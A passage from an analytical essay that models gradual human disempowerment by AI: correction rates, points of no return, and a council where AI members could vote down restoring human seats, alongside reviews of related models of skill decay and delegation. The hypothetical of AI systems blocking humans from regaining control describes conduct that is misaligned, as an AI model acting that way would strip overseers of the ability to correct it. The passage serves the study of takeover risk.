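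Their conclusion also depends on which factors change with calendar time. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), that improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain, because technology advances faster but the safety factor doesn't improve any faster.

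They also consider risks that come from a series of experiments, each of which is dangerous only once, so running them sooner doesn't change the total risk. Opportunities to correct a problem might also be limited to a fixed number. If people will get only three real opportunities, such as three treaty conferences, and each has an independent 30% chance of success, all three will fail 34% of the time. A slower decline helps only if it allows more conferences or makes them more likely to succeed.

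Slowing down technology in general might not help either, since it could also delay the tools people need to make a correction. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their result is about risk from technology as a whole, not about slowing one dangerous use of AI.

### An intermediate average without intermediate outcomes

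So far a correction has only frozen *h*. Suppose instead that it restores *h* to 1 permanently, and take the case with a 37% chance of total loss. People then recover everything 63% of the time and lose everything the other 37%. The average final level of *h* is 63%, although *h* never ends near that level.

A forecast that "people will keep about 60% of their influence on average" could therefore describe a world in which partial loss never happens. The average also doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. Suppose long-run value is proportional to *h*, and losing more than 90% of that value counts as an existential catastrophe. In the continuum, where the average is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. With only two outcomes, the average is higher, at 63%, but a catastrophe is almost four times as likely.

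*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that expected loss can't be used in place of the probability of a catastrophe, and that expected losses in different domains add up whether or not the domains are independent. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 37% chance of total loss and a 63% chance of full recovery. On average, people lose 1.1 of the three. If the domains are independent, people lose all three 5% of the time, keep all three 25% of the time, and end up with a mixture the remaining 70%. If the domains always have the same outcome, people lose all three 37% of the time and never end up with a mixture. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one domain to cause losses in the others, which makes losing all three and keeping all three more likely without changing the average.

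Averages in the research literature should also be read carefully. In simulations by Park and colleagues, average human capability is 0.59 when AI has 85% of expert ability, and 0.16 when it has 90%. But in their equations, each person tends to either keep a skill or lose nearly all of it. An average of 0.59 may therefore describe a population in which some people are still experts and others can do very little.

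### A point of no return at half

This case again uses a constant c = 0.1 and corrections that freeze *h*, but corrections stop working once *h* falls below 0.5. The chance of total loss is then 0.5^(0.1/r), the chance that no correction arrives before people have lost half their influence. It is 50% at r = 0.1, where people have about seven years to act, and 25% at r = 0.05, where they have about fourteen.

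With the threshold, declines that would have left people with 40% or 10% of their influence go to zero instead, so every partial loss leaves them with more than half. Anyone who looked only at the partial losses would conclude that slow declines are mild.

One half is an arbitrary choice, but majority voting is a simple example of such a threshold. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track which coalitions can settle a question. Take a council of five that decides by majority, and replace its members one at a time with AI systems:

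| AI members | Human share of seats | Groups of three humans that can decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 |

The human share of seats falls steadily, but people's ability to decide without AI falls much faster and disappears with the third replacement. From then on, the AI members could vote down any proposal to restore human seats. Just before that, the three remaining humans could still reverse the change, but only if they all agreed.

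Moon and Boudreaux also define a final state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members, and those members could be human dictators or AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would be a way to look for the threshold before crossing it.

### What the model leaves out

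The most optimistic assumption is that corrections last. Suppose r and c are both 0.1, and each correction has about a 10% chance of lapsing every year. The decline is then paused about half the time and resumes after every lapse. After a century, *h* is typically below 1% and still falling, so the continuum disappears and slowness only postpones the loss. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, although some of its technical repairs have lasted longer.

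The model also assumes that AI progress never stalls, as do the accounts that *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises. A permanent stall would freeze *h* much as a correction does. If such a stall had a 5% chance of happening each year, then at r = 0.1 and with the point of no return at half, the chance of total loss would fall from 50% to 35%.

Shocks could work in the opposite direction. Kasirzadeh expects a triggering event to finish off a weakened society, but in the model *h* falls smoothly. Suppose fatal shocks arrive at a constant rate of 2% a year and corrections at 10% a year, and that a correction ends the risk of a shock. The shock comes first in one case out of six, no matter how slowly influence falls.

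Finally, *h* measures only influence, so it doesn't show how well people live or how evenly they share the influence that remains.

### Models by other researchers

The closest counterpart is the model of government institutions in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). It tracks people's capacity to contest AI decisions, which shrinks each year as institutions delegate more and skills go unused. In the model, the loss of capacity becomes irreversible after 40–50 years if erosion is slow, 15–20 years if it is medium and 8–12 years if it is fast. Standard remedies, such as formal channels for challenging an AI decision, delay that point from about 18 years to about 25.

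Sahoo concludes that only the timing is uncertain, not the endpoint. His three settings reach the same endpoint because his equation has no term that could make capacity grow. Capacity can at best hold steady, and only if institutions stop delegating. With full delegation and unused skills, people lose 5%, 17% or 30% of their capacity each year under the three settings. If people also had a chance of correcting the decline, as in c = 0.1h, the endpoint would depend heavily on speed, with a 14%, 58% or 76% chance of total loss.

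The evidence for his rates is also weak. One work he cites for the decay of unused skills is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. His test case is American federal spending on prevention, which he says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, a decline of about 3% a year. That is far slower than his medium setting. He also says the 2007 figure was about 86% of federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent around $2.7 trillion that year. Sahoo acknowledges that his parameters are very uncertain and that smooth equations can't represent revolutions or sudden collapses.

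Park and colleagues do include recovery in their model, but it depends on how much skill people still have. Someone who has lost nearly all of a skill relearns it extremely slowly, even without AI. Recovery takes about 28 units of time if people keep a substantial basis for relearning and about 78 if they keep almost none. Good records and training programmes could therefore help even a society that had stopped using the skills. Park and colleagues say evidence supports their decay rates but not yet the sudden collapse their model predicts, which they call a hypothesis.

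*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the knowledge that a community shares. People add to it by learning things for themselves, and they have less reason to do so when AI gives them good answers. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI can do more harm than good. The model has a tipping point at a critical level of shared knowledge.

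The clearest result about intermediate outcomes comes from Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. They model one person who does some tasks alone, which builds skill, and gives the rest to AI, which lets skill decay. If the person always delegates the same fraction *p*, skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of decay. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates a fifth of the work ends up with two-thirds of full skill, and someone who delegates half ends up with one-third. Every level in between is possible, depending on *p*.

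This changes if people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Their skill then falls, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more. Almost every starting point leads either to full skill or to none. With Δ = 2 and an AI at half of full skill, a person who is exactly as good as the AI and delegates a third of the work is on the boundary, where delegating slightly more eventually leads to no skill and slightly less leads to full skill. Better AI moves the boundary so that more people end up with no skill. AI can also improve people's results for a while before leaving them worse off than if they had never used it.

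This is a model of individual learners, so it is only an analogy for a society. By that analogy, a fixed limit on delegation could make a partial loss stable, whereas choosing whichever option performs better today could make it unstable. Huang and Vishnoi also find that people who delegate everything still keep some skill if they study what the AI produces instead of just accepting it. If the AI has 90% of full skill and learning from it is as strong as decay, they would keep 45% of full skill.
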